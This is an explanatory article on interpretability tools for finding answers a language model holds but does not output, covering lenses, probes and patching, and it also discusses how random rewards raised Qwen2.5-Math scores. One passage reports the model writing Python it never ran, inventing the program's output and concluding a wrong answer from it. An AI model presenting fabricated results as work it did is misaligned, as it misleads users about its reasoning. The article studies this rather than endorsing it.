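# Latent shortcut pathways and answers that language models hold but do not output

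## What does it mean to say a model holds an answer it does not give?

A latent shortcut pathway is a route inside a language model that leads to a correct answer the model does not output on its own. The phrase comes from Yan and colleagues' work on one maths problem in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026).

Question 213 of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, is to find the sum of an infinite series of Fibonacci fractions. The correct answer is 2. Yan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, got it wrong, but answered 2 when they multiplied the activations of a few selected neurons by three. In that run, the token "2" emerged only in the last two of the model's 28 layers.

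The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is mainly about memorisation. It argues that training on unreliable rewards can switch on retrieval of answers to problems the model has already seen. If so, benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a model has stored, and they can jump without the model learning any mathematics. Researchers have made similar claims about quite different models and tasks, where the right answer seems to be readable inside the network even though the output is wrong. The meaning of such a claim depends on what happens between the question and the printed answer.

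### From a question to a token

Language models work on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the maths model, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, according to the configuration in *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text-editing models. The model first replaces each token of the prompt with its embedding, a vector of 3,584 numbers learned in training.

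From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer of a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and it is the only route by which one position can affect another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. In the Qwen2.5 design, as the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes it, a normalisation step rescales the stream before each block. With *x* for the stream at one position, a layer computes

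$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x')),$$

where the attention term also depends on the streams at earlier positions. Because the blocks only add, a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding something that cancels it.

After layer 28 the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Out come 152,064 scores, one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

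$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it increases. The model then draws one token according to these probabilities.

Suppose a model is about to output the final digit of an answer. The wrong digit, "3", has a logit of 6, the correct digit, "2", has a logit of 5, and everything else is far behind. The model outputs "2" in about 27% of draws at temperature 1 and about 19% at temperature 0.7. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, it never outputs "2", even though "2" is a close second. A single wrong answer can therefore come from a model that was nearly right or from one that had no information about the right answer.

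### What a single neuron contributes

Much of the search for stored facts has focused on the MLP blocks. The usual picture comes from Geva, Schuster, Berant and colleagues (2020), who pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that an MLP block has almost the same form as a lookup memory. Each memory cell has a key vector, which responds to some pattern in the input, and a value vector, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to the response. They conjectured that the value vector represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. On this picture, a memorised answer would be a set of value vectors favouring "2", with keys that respond to the question's wording.

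Qwen's MLP has an extra part, a gate:

$$k = \text{SiLU}(x\,W_{\text{gate}}) \odot (x\,W_{\text{up}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i k_i\, w_i.$$

Here *x* is the normalised stream and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU, the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to about zero. Each $w_i$ is a row of a third matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$. A neuron is one term of the sum, consisting of a key $k_i$, a number that depends on the input, and a value $w_i$, a vector that is the same for every input.

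Geva and colleagues used "key" to mean the weights on the input side. Yan and colleagues use it to mean the resulting activation, as does *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and the amplification experiment scales this activation. In the 2020 account the activation is never negative, but with a gate it can be. A neuron with a negative key pushes the stream away from its value vector, and tripling that key pushes the stream further away.

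There are a lot of neurons to choose from. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts them as the number of layers times the width of the MLP, which for Qwen2.5-7B, on the configuration in *Reviser*, gives 28 × 18,944 = 530,432. (Yan and colleagues put the width at 14,336 for the maths version. That is exactly four times 3,584, the conventional ratio for transformers, so it looks like a slip. The formulas work the same way with either number.)

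Scaling a few of these neurons can change an answer because, normalisation aside, the unembedding is linear, so each value vector contributes separately to every logit. In the made-up case, if the chosen neurons together supply 0.8 of the logit of 5 for "2", tripling their keys raises that contribution to 2.4. The logit for "2" then rises to 6.6 and overtakes "3". If the neurons had been inactive, tripling would have had no effect because their keys would have been zero.

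Beyond this direct effect, the altered stream also passes through all the later layers, which may respond in ways that have little to do with the tokens those value vectors promote. So when a right answer appears after amplification, the amplified neurons may have contained it, or amplifying them may have disturbed the computation in later layers.

### Many passes for an answer, one pass for a measurement

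The steps described so far produce one token. The model appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation to produce the next. One run from input to logits is called a forward pass. A written solution of 400 tokens takes 400 forward passes, each with access to the text that earlier passes produced. The model can use this text as scratch paper for calculations far too long for a single pass through its 28 layers.

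Question 213 has a short solution on paper. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so

$$\frac{F_{n+1}}{F_n F_{n+2}} = \frac{1}{F_n} - \frac{1}{F_{n+2}},$$

nearly all the terms cancel, and what remains is $1/F_1 + 1/F_2 = 2$. A model could write out this argument. It could also add up the first few terms and guess the limit, or recall the answer and write some working around it.

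The working itself is often unreliable. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Qwen2.5-Math models frequently write their solutions in the style of Python code without running any code, so the "output" that follows is just more generated text. Yan and colleagues print a transcript for question 213, from a run with the selected neurons turned down, in which the model writes a program to add the first hundred terms, invents an output of 2.999999999999996, and then concludes, in agreement with that figure, that the sum is 3. The first hundred terms add up to 2, to within rounding.

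Lenses and probes are the standard tools for translating a model's inner vectors into candidate answers. Each examines one position in one pass, so the choice of position matters a great deal. At the end of a solution, the working is already part of the input, and a "2" in the residual stream may be a copy of a "2" from the line above. At the end of the question, before any working, a "2" would have to come from that single pass over the prompt, either by recall or by a calculation short enough to fit in 28 layers. Finding it there would be much better evidence of a stored answer. The cause of a wrong final digit can also lie hundreds of tokens earlier, at a position nobody examined.

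Interventions have the same complication. Yan and colleagues applied their scaling at every generation step, so the amplified run differs from the normal run in its written reasoning as well as in its final forward pass.

### Three claims behind "the model knows it"

People who say a model knows an answer it did not give may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

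People who say a model holds an answer may mean that the answer is decodable, that is, someone with access to the activations can recover it. Whether an answer is decodable depends on both the activations and the decoding tool. For example, if a model is asked "Which is larger, 48 or 53?", both numbers are in the residual stream because they are in the prompt. A flexible enough probe, trained on thousands of such questions, could learn to compare the numbers itself and report 53 whether or not the model ever compared them. A failure to decode the answer is also inconclusive, because the model may represent it in a form that the tool cannot detect.

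A stronger claim is that the model's own computation uses the answer. For this to be true, the internal representation must help produce the output, so that changing it changes the output to match. Reading activations cannot establish this. It requires an intervention, such as copying activations from one run into another and checking how the answer changes. Even a successful intervention shows only that the altered components can affect the output, not that they did so in the undisturbed run.

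The remaining claim, which doesn't involve the model's internals, is that some ordinary prompt or repeated sampling would bring the answer out. In the made-up case, where "2" has a 19% chance at temperature 0.7, ten draws will include at least one "2" about 88% of the time. Something similar happens with real questions. When Yan and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-Math at that temperature on another MATH-500 problem, question 42, they got both a correct and an incorrect solution from the same prompt.

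Prompts can affect a model's results even more than luck does. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the work of Shao and colleagues, reports that a prompt with irrelevant content improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. This makes it hard to treat a failure under the default prompt as proof that the model cannot produce an answer.

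This last sense of knowing has two problems. When the answer is a small whole number, enough samples will include it by chance, so the model has to produce it more often than guessing would. And a model that reaches the right answer after a page of working may have worked it out along the way without holding it beforehand, just as a person can "know" 17 × 24 without having memorized the product.

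On question 213, Yan and colleagues wrote that amplification "activates a latent shortcut pathway inaccessible to the base model". "Pathway" is a claim about the model's own computation. "Inaccessible", read at full strength, says that ordinary use would not bring the answer out, and to back that up one would want many samples under several different prompts. A wrong answer in the unmodified run falls well short of it. (Whether any of this deserves the word "knowledge" in a philosopher's sense is a further question.)

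### How an answer can be present and unspoken

Suppose the right answer really is somewhere in the network. There are at least three ways it could fail to come out.

The model might retrieve the answer too weakly. For example, some neurons might add a vector favouring "2", but the keys are small and "3" gets the higher logit. Yan and colleagues favour this account. In the failed run on question 42, they found that MLP blocks in layers 23 to 25 still added to the correct answer, "4", while the residual stream as a whole favoured "3". They attribute the failure to a weaker signal a few layers earlier. If they are right, strengthening the retrieval should be enough to make the model output the correct answer.

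A model might also hold an answer it does not give because later layers override it. The correct token leads partway through the network, and then the last few layers add vectors that favour another token. A layer-by-layer trace would show the correct token's probability rising and then falling. More amplification in the middle layers might help, but it would be more informative to weaken the late layers and check whether the model then outputs the right answer. Question 213 doesn't seem to fit this pattern, at least in the published trace, because the token probabilities stay low throughout the unmodified run, with no visible lead for the late layers to overturn.

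The answer might also never reach the position where the model forms its output. Only attention moves information between positions. If the model works out the answer at the question's tokens but no attention head carries it to the output position, a probe on the question will find the answer even though the output does not reflect it. A lens at the output position would show nothing unusual, and tripling neuron activations there would not strengthen the answer because it is not present at that position.

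## How do researchers read an answer from a model's inner layers?

Researchers can see which answer a model favours partway through its layers by using the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. A pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and Yan and colleagues used it for their layer-by-layer traces. Researchers also train decoders, measure how much single components contribute to an answer, or swap activations between runs. All of these methods can miss an answer or find one that the model isn't using.

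### The logit lens

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and $F_k$ the total that layer *k* adds to it. With $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix and *L* for the number of layers, the model's logits are

$$z = \text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)\, W_U.$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U.$$

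The method needs no training. Repeating it at every layer gives a trace of how the leading tokens change with depth.

Such a trace may not make sense. A network could rotate its stream a little at every layer, rotate it back at the end and produce the same outputs, but the lens would show gibberish in between. In practice, each layer only adds to the stream, which tends to keep a direction's meaning stable from one layer to the next. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note that the intermediate distributions of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, converge fairly steadily on the final one. The lens did much worse on other models of the period. On a sample passage, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

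The lens is also biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a lot of text, once under the lens and once under the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two quite different models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differed by only 0.0068 bits. So if the probability of "2" rises from layer to layer on a maths question, part of the rise may be an effect of the lens that would appear on any text. Traces for unrelated questions would be a useful comparison.

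Part of the trouble is that leaving out the sum treats it as zero, but the average sum isn't zero. Later layers may add nearly the same vector on every input, and the model's output depends on that vector. So when the lens shows no answer at a layer, that is weak evidence that the layer doesn't contain one.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues fix this by training a small translator for each layer:

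$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's representations into the final layer's. Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's output and the model's actual output. For a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B, $A_\ell$ would have about 12.8 million entries, compared with about 545 million for a new unembedding matrix trained for that layer.

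The resulting lens was much less biased than the logit lens and better at predicting the next token. It is trained to match the model's own outputs, not correct answers, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions in the stream that most influenced the lens and erased them from the model's activations. They found that these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat version of the same model, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. This is useful for comparing a model before and after a round of training.

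The tuned lens's training target is a problem for finding unspoken answers, though, because the lens learns to predict the model's final output. If the model is heading for "3", a lens that shows "3" at an early layer is working as trained, even if the stream at that layer also contains a "2". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, raises a similar concern and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

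The tuned lens's extra training doesn't always improve results either. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was right, using features of the lens outputs such as the rank of the chosen token at each layer. On three Llama models, accuracy was 77.6 to 78.2% with the logit lens and 77.5 to 77.9% with the tuned lens. On Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens features gave 75.1%, compared with 56.7% for always guessing the more common outcome. A classifier can flag a "3" as probably wrong even if the activations contain no trace of a "2", so results like these don't show that models "know" the right answer, though they are sometimes cited as evidence of it.

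A newer variant looks beyond the next token. The Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues credit to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), estimates how a small change to the stream at one position would change the final stream at that position and every later one. Averaged over many prompts, these effects form a matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{t'}_{\text{final}}}{\partial h^{t}_{\ell}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

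and the lens decodes $J_\ell h_\ell$ through the usual normalisation and unembedding. In principle it could pick up an answer at the question's tokens that the model will only write down much later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. After that it collapsed towards the model's output, so it would be a poor tool for studying the last two layers of a network.

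### Crediting a single component

Lenses read the whole stream at once. Since the stream is a sum, it is also possible to ask how much each term contributed to a token's logit, a method known as direct logit attribution. Let *e* be the token embedding, and let $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ be the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $\ell$. For a model with Qwen's kind of normalisation, the final logit of token *t* is

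$$z_t = \frac{1}{s}\, u_t \cdot \Big(e + \sum_{\ell} a_\ell + \sum_{\ell} m_\ell\Big).$$

A component *c* contributes $u_t \cdot c / s$ directly to the token's logit, where *s* is the size by which the final normalisation divides the stream, and $u_t$ is the token's column of the unembedding matrix multiplied by the normalisation's fixed weights. An attention block's contribution can be split among its heads in the same way, and an MLP's among its neurons, where neuron *i* contributes $k_i\,(u_t \cdot w_i)/s$. In the earlier example, the 0.8 of the logit for "2" that came from the made-up neurons was a direct logit attribution.

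Attributing the difference between two tokens' logits is usually better than attributing the answer's logit alone. If a component raises every logit by 5, single-logit attribution would credit it with adding 5 to the answer's logit, even though it doesn't change the probabilities.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied this kind of attribution to five attention heads they suspected of copying false labels from the prompt. On average, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04. The paper describes normalising each head's output before unembedding it. Dividing by the size of the whole stream keeps the scores additive, while dividing by the size of the head's own output would make a small contribution look as large as a big one.

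Direct logit attribution counts only a component's direct effect on the output. It leaves out the effect of information that later components read, which is much of what a component writes. For example, suppose a sentence mentions that Mary and John went to a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small completes it with "Mary". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, summarise an earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues of how the model does this. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about where the repeated name appeared in the sentence. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read that signal, shift their attention to the other name and copy it to the output. Direct logit attribution would give the later heads most of the credit because they write the name, even though they depend on the earlier heads to pick the right one.

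The same thing could happen with a memorised answer. If a middle layer retrieves it in some internal form and a late layer converts that form into the token "2", attribution will point to the late layer.

### When an answer seems to appear at the last moment

Traces of an answer often plot its probability at each layer. The softmax makes these plots easy to misread.

Suppose that at a middle layer the lens gives a formatting token, say an opening brace, a logit of 20. The correct answer has 12, a rival answer has 11, and every other token is low enough to ignore. The answer's probability is

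$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{20}+e^{12}+e^{11}} \approx 0.03\%.$$

The last layers then lower the formatting token to 9 and leave everything else alone. Now the answer has

$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{9}+e^{12}+e^{11}} \approx 71\%.$$

The answer's logit stays constant throughout the network and is always higher than its rival's. But its probability stays near zero for most of the network and rises sharply at the end, so a plot of probabilities makes it look as though the last layers found the answer.

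A network in which the last layers really do supply the answer can give the same plot:

| | Competitor removed: middle | Competitor removed: end | Answer added: middle | Answer added: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of formatting token | 20 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Logit of correct answer | 12 | 12 | 3.1 | 12 |
| Logit of rival answer | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Probability of correct answer | 0.03% | 71% | 0.03% | 71% |

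Researchers can tell these two cases apart from the raw logits, but not from the probabilities. If the last layers only remove the brace, the answer's logit is 1 above the rival answer's at both layers. If they add the answer, its logit starts 7.9 below the rival's and ends 1 above. Recomputing the softmax over only the two candidate answers also shows the difference. The answer's probability stays at 73% in the first case and rises from about 0.04% to 73% in the second.

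Researchers then use attribution by component to find which blocks are responsible. When the last layers only remove the formatting token, they get an attribution score of about −11 on that token and zero on the answer. When the answer actually arrives in those layers, they score +8.9 on it.

This comparison works only if the normalisation stays fixed across layers. An ordinary logit lens rescales the stream separately at each layer. If the last layers double the stream's size by writing something unrelated to any of these tokens, rescaling turns scores of 12 and 11 into 6 and 5.5, which halves the answer's lead even though no layer has changed it. Using the final pass's value of *s* for every layer avoids this.

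In Yan and colleagues' amplified run on question 213, "2" emerged late, which would fit either case. Telling the two cases apart would require the logits of "2", of the wrong answers and of whatever formatting tokens ranked first before "2" did.

### Probes, and why a lens is a stricter test

All the tools so far look for an answer in a form the unembedding can read. A probe drops that requirement. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it computes

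$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $\hat{y}$ gives a probability for each possible label, and training sets *W* and *b* from examples with known labels. The labels might be the ten digits, or simply "right" and "wrong". Success on new examples means that the label is decodable from the layer with a linear function.

Halawi and colleagues point out that high accuracy with the logit lens implies high accuracy for a probe, while the reverse does not hold. The logit lens is itself a linear probe, with weights taken from the unembedding. Normalisation divides all the logits by the same positive number, so it has no effect on which token comes first. If the lens ranks the right digit first on 80% of questions, a linear probe could score 80% simply by adopting the same weights, and it may find better ones. (With too few training examples a real probe might still do worse, but that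 would be a failure of training.)

A probe can succeed where the lens fails, because a probe can use any direction in the residual stream. For example, a layer might represent the answer along directions that don't favour one digit over another when read through the unembedding. A probe could then be right every time while the lens did no better than chance. A later layer may convert that representation into a token, or perhaps no later layer reads it at all.

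Halawi and colleagues call probe accuracy a low bar when the task is easy and the activations have many dimensions. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any two-way labelling of up to 3,585 points, barring coincidences in how the points line up. A probe trained on all 500 problems in MATH-500 could therefore perfectly fit labels assigned by coin flip, so only its accuracy on questions outside the training set is informative.

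Finding the answer with the lens is more informative, because the answer then lies along a direction that the model's output layer reads. But this doesn't show that the model uses the answer, since later layers can cancel it. Halawi and colleagues studied a setting where accuracy falls in the later layers.

### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new examples doesn't settle how much of its accuracy comes from the representation and how much from the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this question in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

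Hewitt and Liang's main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags, using activations from ELMo, an older language model. They built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

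A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it did almost as well on a task with no linguistic content, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the usual way of keeping such probes simple, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

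Measuring selectivity can also change which layer appears to hold the information. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the logic of these controls. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that the representation is useless for the control task. That seems right, because a control task built on word identity is easier when the activations make word identity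 easy to read. The control score therefore partly measures the representation.

Control tasks also measure only how well a probe can memorise, so they would not detect a probe that itself computes whether 48 or 53 is larger. Running the same probe on a network with random weights would be a better check. If the probe still picks the larger number, the probe is doing the comparison.

Researchers now design controls around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would work when patched. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these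 controls in all 50 cases, so position alone can't explain their performance. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### From decoding to intervention

No control task can show that the model uses what a probe finds. One way to test that is to delete it. Amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, takes the direction *w* that a trained probe relies on and removes it from the activations:

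$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If deleting information from a model's inner layers makes the model do worse at a task, that information was probably contributing. But the deletion can also damage other information. If performance doesn't change, the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP block. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrite that component's output with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

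Most patches only shift the answer part of the way, so researchers use a score. Let *d* be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The recovery score is

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{base}}}{d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{base}}},$$

where the base run is the Colosseum sentence and the source run is the Eiffel Tower sentence. With made-up numbers, suppose *d* is −4 in the base run, 6 in the source run and 1 after the patch. The score is 5/10, or 50%. The patched model also now prefers "Paris", which a score based only on the top answer would count as a complete success.

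A patch can score 100% without localising anything. When two sentences have the same length and their words line up, copying the entire stream at every position of one layer always gives 100%, because everything later in the network depends on the input only through that layer. To localise information, researchers need a high score from a much smaller patch. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Some components normally contribute little but compensate when another one fails, so patching or deleting a part the model was using can have little effect on the output.

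To test for a stored answer, researchers would take activations from a run in which the model answers correctly and patch them into a run in which it doesn't. This shows where the two runs differ. But the patched activations bring the right answer in from the successful run, so a successful patch doesn't show that the failing run already contained it.

### When patching wakes a path the model doesn't use

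The trouble gets worse when researchers patch a single direction inside a component. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the component's activations on two inputs, and *v* is a vector of length one, patching from A into B along *v* gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

Methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS) use training to find a direction *v* that has the desired effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that this training can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

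Makelov and colleagues' smallest example is a network with one input *x*, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals *x*. The input affects the output only through $h_3$. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. $h_2$ is strongly connected to the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

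Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the patch had changed the input. But the patch left $h_3$ unchanged and used the variation in the disconnected unit $h_1$ to switch on the dormant unit $h_2$.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John sentences. They scored each patch by how much of the model's preference for the correct name it erased, so 0% means no change and 100% means the model favors neither name. Patching the whole MLP block in layer 8 scored −8%, so it slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. Patching one DAS direction inside the same block scored 46.7%. Removing the part of that direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero lowered the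 score to 13.5%. Most of the effect had therefore depended on a part of the direction that has no influence on the block's output.

They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed this check. Its score fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% after the same kind of removal. MLP activations have more dimensions in which the illusion can arise, because the output matrix maps a wide vector to a narrower one. At least three quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2 Small's MLP have no effect on the block's output. For Qwen2.5-7B in the *Reviser* configuration, the share would be at least 81%.

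Wu and colleagues dispute this reading of the result, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are partly conventional, since rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction look like the real one. They also describe another interpretation, in which the component contains two signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one, but they think it unlikely that so many MLP blocks would contain such perfectly balanced pairs.

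Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place, a check that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. The effects of perpendicular parts of a state roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole final state at the last position gave a recovery score of 100% by construction, while one DAS direction gave about 300%, so the rest of the state must have contributed roughly −200%. Training DAS to match the total effect, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. A score above 100% is therefore not extra evidence that researchers have found where the model stores something.

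Yan and colleagues amplify neurons rather than patch them, but tripling a neuron's activation can also push it to values it never reaches on ordinary prompts. A path that works only at those values would be literally latent, and the unmodified model might never use it.

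## Why did training on meaningless rewards raise a model's maths scores?

The work on question 213 grew out of a 2025 result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points after training that used coin flips to decide which of its answers to reward. A model can't learn mathematics from coin flips, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had or from the way the test measured it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and only some imply that the model held the answers before training.

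### The method and the puzzle

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For maths, the program usually compares the final answer with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such programs, traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

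DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and so did the experiments on random rewards. For each problem the model writes a group of *G* responses. Response *i* gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

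If four responses get rewards of (1, 0, 1, 0), their advantages are (1, −1, 1, −1). Training then raises the probability of every token in the responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of every token in the others, so it reinforces a bad step in a rewarded solution as much as a good one.

If a coin flip sets each reward, right and wrong responses both have an average advantage of zero. It doesn't help if most of the model's responses are right to begin with, because then most of the penalised responses are right too. Gupta and Joshi describe theoretical work in which learning speed is proportional to

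$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that get a reward and $\rho^-$ is the share of right responses that don't. For coin flips both are 0.5, so *J* is zero and the model should drift without learning.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of maths problems and tested it on another, MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

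| Which responses got a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Those matching a wrong answer that the untrained model commonly gave | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with anything in an answer box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards still raised scores by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. At a chance of zero, nothing changed, as expected, because every advantage was zero. But Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. What random rewards bring out seems to depend on the model.

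### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a safety feature of GRPO. The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, and it limits how far each token's probability should move in the process. Let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. Each token contributes

$$\min\{\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\}$$

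to the quantity that training maximises, where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. A typical ε is 0.2.

For a positive advantage, this quantity stops growing once $\rho$ passes 1.2, so training stops pushing the token up. For a negative advantage, the downward push stops once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. With random rewards, each token is equally likely to have either sign. The effects average out as follows:

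- While $\rho$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes cancel.
- Above 1.2, lucky flips do nothing and unlucky flips still push down, so the average push is downward.
- Below 0.8, unlucky flips do nothing and lucky flips still push up, so the average push is upward.

Clipping therefore pulls a token back towards its starting probability from either side. But a probability can't exceed 1, and this breaks the symmetry for tokens the model strongly prefers:

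| Probability at the start of the batch | Upward push below | Downward push above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 (impossible) |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The token at 0.85 can rise to 1, and it is pushed back up only if it falls below 0.68. The token at 0.02 is no longer pushed up once it passes 0.024. Neither threshold is a hard limit, since one large update can overshoot it. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so tokens above about 0.83 tend to rise from batch to batch, and the model's existing habits become stronger.

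One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is writing Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

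A change in the mix of responses could explain roughly half of the gain from random rewards. If the accuracy of each kind of response stayed the same and only the mix changed, the overall score would rise by 10 points, to about 59.5%. This estimate is crude because the questions that the model first answered in prose may differ in difficulty from the others.

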